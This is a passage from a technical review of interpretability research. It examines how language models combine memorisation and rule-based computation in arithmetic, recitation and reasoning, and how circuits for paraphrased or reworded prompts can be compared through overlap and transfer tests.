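*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how models, mainly Llama 3 8B, answer short arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

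Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

Several weak rules can together pick out one answer. In an invented example, a rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. A rule for results ending in 8 reduces them to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 leaves only 158. None of these rules stores the answer to 226 − 68, and each also applies to problems that were not in the model's training data.

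Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by switching off all those that followed one kind of rule. Accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem than when they switched off as many neurons from rules that didn't apply.

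On average, problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons matching the failed problems gave the correct answer less total support. This resembles the weak signals Yang and colleagues found in failed prompts, although the prompts here differ in their numbers rather than their wording.

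Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. That conclusion depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. A set of range and remainder rules that covered every case would be one, even if it looked nothing like the method taught in school. Llama 3 also represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes digit-by-digit addition an unnatural method for it.

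This account would explain why the curvature edit damages arithmetic. Each neuron contributes to only some problems, so its weights could look flat on average, much like those used to recall a memorised passage. The two studies used different models, so nobody has shown that the edit removes these neurons.

### Starting and continuing a recitation

A recited passage is a single stored item, unlike an arithmetic rule, which applies to many inputs. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for circuits that produce recitation in GPT-Neo-125m, a small open model. From about 16 million Wikipedia passages, they selected 4,047 whose first 50 tokens led the model to reproduce the next 50 exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the original text, which located the point where one more token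 determines whether the model recites the passage.

They built pairs of prompts to separate starting a recitation from continuing one. The table gives shortened examples.

| Test | Main prompt and next token | Contrasting prompt and next token |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | "Kim Woon-sung … is a South Korean fencer" → "who" (the memorised text has a full stop) | "Seong Nak-gun … is a South Korean sprinter" → full stop |
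| Continuing | "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter." → "He" | "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter who" → "competed" |

The circuit for starting had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total, and the smallest circuit for continuing had only 14. Both had a faithfulness of at least 0.95 on their own test.

The starting circuit also worked on the continuing test. Replacing its activations with those from the contrasting prompts cut the share of memorised next tokens from 97% to 13%, as much as replacing everything in the model. On the starting test, the continuing circuits produced only 41% to 73% of the full effect. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a recitation can also keep it going, but not the reverse. The 73% came from a continuing circuit with 141 connections, the same number as the starting circuit, and the 41% came from the one with 14, so size accounts for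 part of the difference.

They then tested the starting circuit on continuing-type prompts from other kinds of text, using noising to stop a recitation and denoising to restore one. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the memorised token was the model's top choice.

| Text | Memorised passage | After noising | Contrasting prompt | After denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 77.6% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 50.0% |
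| Emails | 86.4% | 3.3% | 19.6% | 51.5% |
| Web pages | 90.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 47.4% |

Interventions that stop the model from reciting one text also work well on other texts, but those that restore recitation carry over only partly. The researchers suggest that different kinds of text may trigger recitation through different mechanisms.

Noising may transfer well for reasons that have little to do with memory, because almost any damage to the model's predictions would also stop a recitation. When the researchers applied noising to the 14-connection circuit on web pages, the model predicted the memorised token in 4.5% of cases, the token that normally follows the contrasting prompt in 18.0%, and neither in at least 77%. Noising therefore mostly broke the model's prediction instead of switching it from recitation to ordinary writing.

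The starting test may also fail to isolate memorisation, because the activations that make a full stop more likely come from the contrasting passage about Seong Nak-gun, which the model has not memorised. Those activations might carry only the information that the sentence should end here. A researcher could check whether the circuit is specific to memory by repeating the search on passages that the model has never seen but continues with equal confidence. The circuits also performed poorly when the team replaced activations with zeros or averages.

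### Memorised exceptions built on a rule

Recall is easier to distinguish from calculation when a model has memorised a wrong answer, because the two then give different results. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and made 5% of the training answers wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers, with false sums such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", where the training text also states that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen.

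The models learned the rule before the exceptions. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the problems that had false answers in the training data, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. At about step 5,000, it began to switch to the false answers. By the end of training, it gave nearly all the false answers and also answered new problems correctly.

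*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models (2026)* reports the opposite order in Pythia models. Before basic generalisation appeared, they had already memorised much of the text they recite. The tasks are different, since no rule gives another answer when a model recites a passage repeated many times in its training text.

The addition model still calculated the true answers after it had memorised the false ones. For the problems with false answers, the logit lens gave the correct first digit about half the time at layer 2 and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, it almost never gave the correct digit and gave the memorised digit nearly 100% of the time.

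Du and colleagues next extracted one circuit for correct answers to new questions and another for memorised answers. In the task about relationships, the circuit for new questions appeared to lie inside the memorisation circuit. This alone doesn't show that memory depends on the rule. Components that calculate the right answer might belong to the memorisation circuit only because they compete with the wrong answer.

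A further experiment gave evidence against that explanation. To work out that the answer is Helen, the model must first identify Drew, but it could recall a memorised wrong answer without doing so. The team removed the information about Drew that a linear probe could read from the activations. If the calculation had only competed with the memory, removing this information should have made the memorised answer more likely. It became less likely, especially when the information was removed at layer 2, though the effect on correct answers to new questions was larger.

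In the addition model, memorisation slightly changed neurons that already followed broad patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues describe. One neuron had been strongly active for sums in certain ranges, including 3536 + 4028. After the model memorised the false answer to that problem, the neuron's activation on it fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the upper layers' activations from before memorisation sharply reduced the influence of memorised answers but had little effect on new problems.

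Du and colleagues suggest that memorised answers are fragile because the model falls back on its calculation when recall fails. In their experiment, that would turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is the reverse of a flip. If a model has memorised the correct answer to a test question and also has a working rule, it should still answer correctly when recall fails. Lost memory can therefore cause a flip only if the model lacks the rule or the rule also fails on the new wording.

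### One direction for reasoning and recall

Reasoning and recall share components in these small models, but a larger model might still have a signal that sets the balance between them. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found such a signal in four families of open models. At each layer, they took the average residual stream vector at the last token of questions that call for reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that call for recall. The result, r, is a steering vector like the one in *Fragile Reasoning*. Adding r should push the model towards reasoning, and subtracting it should push the model towards recall.

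The team added r on reasoning questions and subtracted it on factual ones, after tuning the strength of the change on separate questions. Accuracy did not fall in any test, but the gains varied widely. On the reasoning questions from one broad exam, Gemma 2 9B improved from 29.2% to 44.7%, and Mistral 7B only from 20.8% to 21.7%. The gains on GSM8K were between 0.8 and 4.1 percentage points.

The direction r comes from contrasting kinds of question, such as maths problems and trivia, rather than answers a model worked out and answers it had stored. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning the exam questions required, and these ratings correlated strongly with the questions' positions along r (0.84 in Llama 3 8B). This shows that r tracks how much reasoning a question seems to require. A model could represent a problem as one that needs reasoning and still answer it from memory.

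One experiment comes closer to testing memorisation. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and creates 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details. When the researchers subtracted r, accuracy fell more on these versions than on the original problems, where a small subtraction slightly improved it. They infer that the models had memorised some of GSM8K. But accuracy on the new versions may be more sensitive to any disturbance, and the researchers could check this by subtracting a random direction of the same length.

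*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same after further training. It compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning to solve GSM8K problems, using 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. In each version, a single direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00. But the two versions' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 across layers, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

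The perfect scores are weak evidence of reasoning, because a classifier given only the words of the questions had an AUC of 0.99. The change of direction is also hard to interpret. Two unrelated directions in a 1,024-dimensional space would normally have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so a good deal of the old direction remained. Nabi tested each direction only on the version it came from. Applying the old direction to the new version's activations, a frozen-probe test, would show whether it still separates the questions.

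### Grammar and paraphrase remain untested

None of these experiments examines a case where paraphrasing a question changes the model's answer, and none tests subject-verb agreement. GSM-Symbolic comes closest to testing rewording, but it changes the numbers and therefore the correct answers. The positional stress test on OLMo-2 changed the prompts but measured only recitation.

The curvature edit would be a reasonable starting point for a direct test. A researcher could take factual questions that a model answers correctly in their published wording, and divide them into those it gets wrong when they are paraphrased and those it still gets right. If the model fails on paraphrases because it memorised the published wording, the edit should destroy more of the correct answers to the original questions in the first group than in the second. The two groups would need to contain equally common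 facts, because the edit damages rare ones most.

For grammar, a researcher could measure the model's accuracy on phrases like "The key to the cabinets" and "The cloud to the spoons" before and after the edit. A model that relies on stored phrases should lose more accuracy on familiar phrases than on nonsense ones. Equal losses would be harder to interpret, since the edit might have damaged either a general rule or rules of thumb that apply to both kinds of phrase.

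## Whether a different circuit means a different mechanism

Suppose a researcher extracts one circuit from phrases like "The key to the cabinets" and another from phrases like "The cabinets' key", and finds that they share only half of their connections. The model may still handle both wordings by the same mechanism. Even if it makes more mistakes on the possessives, the new circuit may not be the cause.

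A different circuit doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism if the model has more than one route to the same result. For example, two attention heads might both carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the last position, when either head would be enough. A search that removes connections one at a time can drop either head as long as it keeps the other, and a trivial difference between two sets of phrases may determine which one it drops. The two circuits will then look different even though the model uses both heads every time.

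### Measuring overlap and transfer

Researchers usually compare circuits using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both. Feldhus and colleagues measured it for reworded instructions. It depends on the circuits' sizes as well as their contents. If one circuit has 100 connections and another has the same 100 plus 100 more, their similarity is 100/200 = 0.5, although the larger circuit contains everything in the smaller one.

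Interpreting an overlap also requires knowing what chance and the same wording would give. In a model with 10,000 connections, two random sets of 500 would share about 25, an overlap of 25/975, or 0.026. When Rai and colleagues extracted circuits from two separate halves of the same data, the circuits overlapped by only 0.58. An overlap of 0.5 between circuits for two wordings is therefore close to what the same wording would give.

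A transfer test shows whether the structural difference matters. Researchers run wording A's circuit on wording B and compare it with B's own circuit:

shortfall (A → B) = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name, once with ordinary names and once with labels such as "Person X", and found a circuit for each version. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is roughly the share of the model's preference for the right answer that the circuit preserves on its own. On the labels, the label circuit scored 0.83 and the name circuit 0.56. On the names, the name circuit scored 0.73 and the label circuit 0.60. The circuit found on each version was the more faithful one there, which is better evidence of a difference in processing than the circuits' overlap of 0.30.

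### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Transfer tests also help prevent the opposite mistake of assuming that one faithful circuit means one mechanism. Rai and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's circuits for addition and for the object-in-box task with a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two tasks.

| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
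| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. You can't tell from its scores that it is mostly the two single-task circuits joined together. A cruder gradient method reproduced this pattern in seven of nine task pairs. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.

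A researcher who pools several wordings and finds one faithful circuit therefore can't conclude that the model treats them alike.

### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues next made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the number of people or boxes, the form of the sentence, or the kind of label. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. To allow for chance, they resampled each set of 200 test prompts many times and measured how far apart two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could be. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall in faithfulness was larger than that difference.

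| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues suggest that in a one-way pair, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Some pairs could equally be explained by one circuit performing poorly on all questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the fifth of eight boxes scored 0.75 on its own questions and 0.77 on questions about the third box. Its score did not fall, but this counts as a failed transfer because the third box's own circuit scored 1.08. In other one-way pairs, the score does fall. The circuit for the first box scored 0.80 on its own questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

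The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because a circuit that is poor everywhere can't produce a failure in both directions. Three of them compare ordinary names with letter labels, one in each model. Another compares prompts about three people with prompts that contain an extra sentence, and the remaining three involve the eighth box. Some of the shortfalls are small. On questions about the fourth box, the eighth box's circuit scored 0.92 and the fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98.

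None of the seven pairs is a paraphrase. The closest test of paraphrasing used three ways of asking Llama 3.1 8B for a sum, and the circuits for these wordings overlapped by 0.51 to 0.56. The circuit from "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had a faithfulness of 0.97 on its own wording, 0.98 on "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and 1.01 on "How much is 20 plus 40?" It worked about equally well on all three, even though the overlaps suggest that the circuit changes substantially with the wording.

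Across the 136 pairs, overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

### Grouping the inputs first

Because averaging can merge two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues add a step before extracting any circuit:

1. For each input, they estimate how much every connection matters to the answer.
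2. They keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total and record every connection as kept or not kept.
3. They compress these records to 20 numbers per input and use a standard clustering method to group similar inputs.
4. They extract a separate circuit from each group and test it on all the inputs.

When the data contained different tasks, the grouping put examples of only one task in each group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, it separated the two variants, placing 87% to 100% of examples in a group dominated by their own variant. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly divided the work between the variants, and in a fifth the division was weaker. As a control, they also split the inputs at random, which gave some division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

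Within a single task, the researchers also set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic setting produced too many. Grouping could suggest which questions a model handles unusually, but so far it has found only the starkest differences.

### Common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task and the prompt layout fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model is given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue it with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a control set sampled in proportion to frequency. They extracted a circuit three times for each of the five word sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

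| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band. The difference is statistically reliable in every model, but tiny compared with the variation between repeated extractions. In Pythia-1.4B, two extractions from the same band overlap by only 0.385, yet they work equally well on each other's data. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised but perform the same function.

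They also started with the connections common to all five sets and measured how much accuracy improved when they added the connections specific to one band:

transfer efficiency = average improvement on other bands / improvement on own band

In Pythia-1.4B, the improvement was 0.733 on other bands and 0.756 on the band itself, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. These percentages may overstate how well the connections work across bands. In all five models, the improvement equals the whole gap between the common connections and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that connections found in only one band contribute almost nothing. The test may also have added connections shared by two, three or four bands, which would help on other bands. This problem doesn't affect the accuracies in the table, because they come from complete circuits.

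As further evidence, the team copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. But the copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the state may already contain the answer. The result shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but they may still reach it by different steps.

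Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

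### How a loose test hides differences

Testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components, instead of only the selected ones, inflates its accuracy. It also hides differences between circuits, because two circuits that use the same heads and MLP layers get identical scores even if they share no connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five sets of words. In Pythia-1.4B, these had an accuracy of 0.12 in a strict test that kept only the selected connections and about 0.97 in the loose test, which is the increase of 85 percentage points mentioned earlier. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. The strict test shows that the common connections are far from a complete circuit, and that the rest of the circuit can come from different places in different extractions.

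### Agreement with common and rare nouns

The team repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, again with 75 circuits. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and an attractor from the same frequency band.

On average, the circuits kept 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to at most 0.9%. In the three bands that the researchers could match for word length, circuits did only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points better on their own band than on the others. Only the 1.9-point difference, in Pythia-410M, was statistically significant after correction for testing five models. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger here, and the asymmetry in transfer was reversed in four of the five models.

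Circuits found using common nouns also worked on rarer nouns. They might have failed if the model had memorised which verb goes with each common noun and used a rule for rarer ones. But the test included no nouns from the rarest band, because none were usable. The circuits also treat each MLP layer as one unit, so thousands of stored associations in a layer would look the same as a single rule.

### A test with two known mechanisms

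A method for testing whether circuits transfer is useful only if it can also find that they don't, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which two mechanisms differ and one of them is memorisation.

The first token of each prompt is a cue that determines how the model should answer. With the copying cue, the model has to find the last token's earlier occurrence in the prompt and answer with the token that followed it. With the memory cue, it has to look up the last token in a fixed table that pairs each token with another. If a prompt contains "7 3" and ends in "7", the correct answer is 3 with the copying cue. If the table pairs 7 with 9, the correct answer with the memory cue is 9, which doesn't appear in the prompt. The two prompts differ by only one token, much as a question and its rewording may.

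The team trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and 128 numbers per vector, on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt. Seven reached at least 99% accuracy on both tasks.

Before extracting any circuit, the researchers checked that the two tasks used different parts of each model. A model passed if removing all the attention heads in its later three layers damaged copying but not memory, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. Six of the seven models passed.

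They then ran the same extraction and comparisons as before. Circuits from repeated extractions with the same cue had an overlap of 0.79, and each was almost perfectly accurate on the other's data (a ratio of 0.999). Circuits for different cues had an overlap of 0.21, compared with about 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The transfer efficiency between cues was −0.06, so the connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other. A circuit tested with the wrong cue was right 58% of the time in a choice between the two tasks' answers, where guessing gives 50%. All six models showed the same pattern. The copying circuits were also larger, with 73 to 91 connections compared with 29 to 47 in the memory circuits.

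This is direct evidence that circuit comparison can distinguish a rule from a memorised mapping, at least in an easy case. It was easy partly because the researchers selected models in which attention handled one task and MLPs the other. The separation would be less clear in the networks that Du and colleagues trained on false sums, where memorised answers depended partly on the same components as the rule. The cue also identified which prompts to compare, but with a real flip, nobody knows in advance which questions the model has memorised. Running Rai and colleagues' grouping step on these six models with the cues hidden would show whether it can find the two kinds of prompt.

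### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Rai and colleagues conclude that one task can involve several mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many circuits can reflect one mechanism. Both conclusions can be right, because the studies changed different things and used different standards.

| | Rai and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Number of items, sentence form, position or labels | How common the words were |
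| Circuit size | Fixed at 5% of connections | Chosen by the search |
| Score | Preserved preference for the right answer | Share of right answers |
| Chance variation | Choice of test prompts | Repeated extractions as well |

A model probably won't use a different mechanism when the words change but the layout stays the same. It may use one when asked about the eighth box instead of the first, because it has to find information in a different place.

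The scores also differ in sensitivity. Suppose the right answer has a lead of 4.0 logits in the full model, and one circuit preserves 3.9 of this and another 3.2. Rai and colleagues' measure would register the loss, but accuracy would not change because both circuits would still give the right answer. However, their allowance for chance covers only the test prompts. Extracting the circuit from a new sample of prompts might produce a better or worse one, so some of their failed transfers may not recur.

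Bayat Makou and colleagues could have missed several kinds of difference. Their test on copying reliably detects an advantage only if it is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also keep or remove each connection at all token positions together, so the circuits would not show whether two sets of words use the same connection at different positions. The circuits would also not show differences inside a head or MLP.

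### Circuits for single prompts

Both studies average over hundreds of prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task. For each attention head, they searched for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does. A signal is what one earlier component contributes along one direction. They then traced the components that sent those signals and repeated the process back through the model.

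The prompts mentioned the correct name either first or second and used 15 wordings, some of which opened with "While" or "Then". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the wording. The effect of rewording on a circuit can therefore depend on the model.

One of GPT-2's name mover heads appeared in the circuits for both orders but received very different signals. When the right name came second, signals from four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head received more general signals about parallel structure. Comparing only which heads are present would not reveal this difference, so shared components don't prove a shared mechanism either. Language models wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals, and the descriptions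 were judged to fit the text better than chance for only 63% of signals in GPT-2 and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

Franco and colleagues interpret the groups as distinct mechanisms, but the transfer results from Rai and colleagues are less clear. The circuit found on prompts with the right name first scored 0.52 on prompts with the right name second, compared with 0.85 for those prompts' own circuit. But it scored only 0.59 on the prompts it came from, so most of the gap comes from that circuit being weak. The circuit found on prompts with the right name second scored 0.55 on prompts with the right name first, almost as high as the 0.59 for their own circuit.

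### Consistency and specificity

The size of the units can decide whether two circuits look alike. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They defined a task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of its single-example circuits. A circuit is consistent if it covers most of each example's own circuit. It is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does:

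specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by an average of 58, the gap is 2 points. The table shows the results for the main extraction method.

| Unit | Share of each example's circuit covered (median) | Average specificity gap |
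|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

A paraphrase could appear to change none of a circuit or nearly all of it, depending on the size of the units being compared. Even unrelated tasks seem to use the same circuit when the units are large. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. When the units are single neurons, two examples of the same task seem to use different circuits. Neurons can be more consistent than this, as in the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, but the sentences in that study were much more uniform than exam questions.

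The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the extraction method. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.23 between circuits that two methods extracted for the same task, but 0.56 between circuits that one method extracted for two different tasks. A difference between the circuits for two wordings is therefore informative only if the researcher used the same method and settings for both.

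### Stability and generalisation

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores every connection by how much removing it changes performance, instead of choosing which connections belong to a circuit. Sun then compares two kinds of problem by the rank correlation between their scores. If three connections score 5, 3 and 1 on one kind and 50, 30 and 10 on the other, the correlation is 1 because their order is the same.

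Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on additions in which each number had one to eight digits, which gives 64 kinds of problem. With a cutoff of 0.6, these formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers never changes the sum. Accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Swapping the numbers is thus a meaning-preserving input perturbation that affects both the apparent circuit and the answers.

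The two are only correlated. The number of families depends on the cutoff, with one family at 0.4 and almost as many families as kinds of problem near 1. Rank correlation also gives thousands of unimportant connections as much weight as the few that matter. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Sun didn't test whether the structural differences correspond to differences in function. Running each family's circuit on the other families' problems would test this.

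### When a paraphrase has changed the mechanism

A researcher who suspects that a paraphrase has changed the mechanism should extract several circuits for each wording from separate samples, using the same method and circuit size. She should then test every circuit on new questions in both wordings, keeping only that circuit's connections. The table shows three possible results, with invented scores for wordings A and B.

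| A's circuit on A | B's circuit on A | B's circuit on B | A's circuit on B | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | Same mechanism, even if overlap is low |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.88 | B's circuit is poor everywhere |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.50 | The wordings rely on different connections |

The last result would justify claiming that the connections differ if both shortfalls clearly exceeded the variation between repeated extractions. Claiming that the mechanisms differ also requires interventions. Removing the connections found only in A's circuits should damage answers to A but not to B, and removing those found only in B's should do the reverse. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this kind of check to confirm that copying and memory were separate.

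She should also locate the difference. For "The key to the cabinets" and "The cabinets' key", she could copy the direction that encodes the subject's number from one wording to the other, in a middle layer before the model has selected a verb. If the verb follows the copied number, the model uses the same representation of number for both wordings from that layer on, and the difference is limited to how it finds the subject.

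Even a proven change of mechanism may not explain why an answer flips. As with probes, the researcher has to compare the questions that flipped with those that stayed correct. If both groups rely on the new circuit, the change can't be the whole reason for the failures. The change is a plausible cause if only the wrong answers depend on the new circuit and the correct ones still depend on the original.
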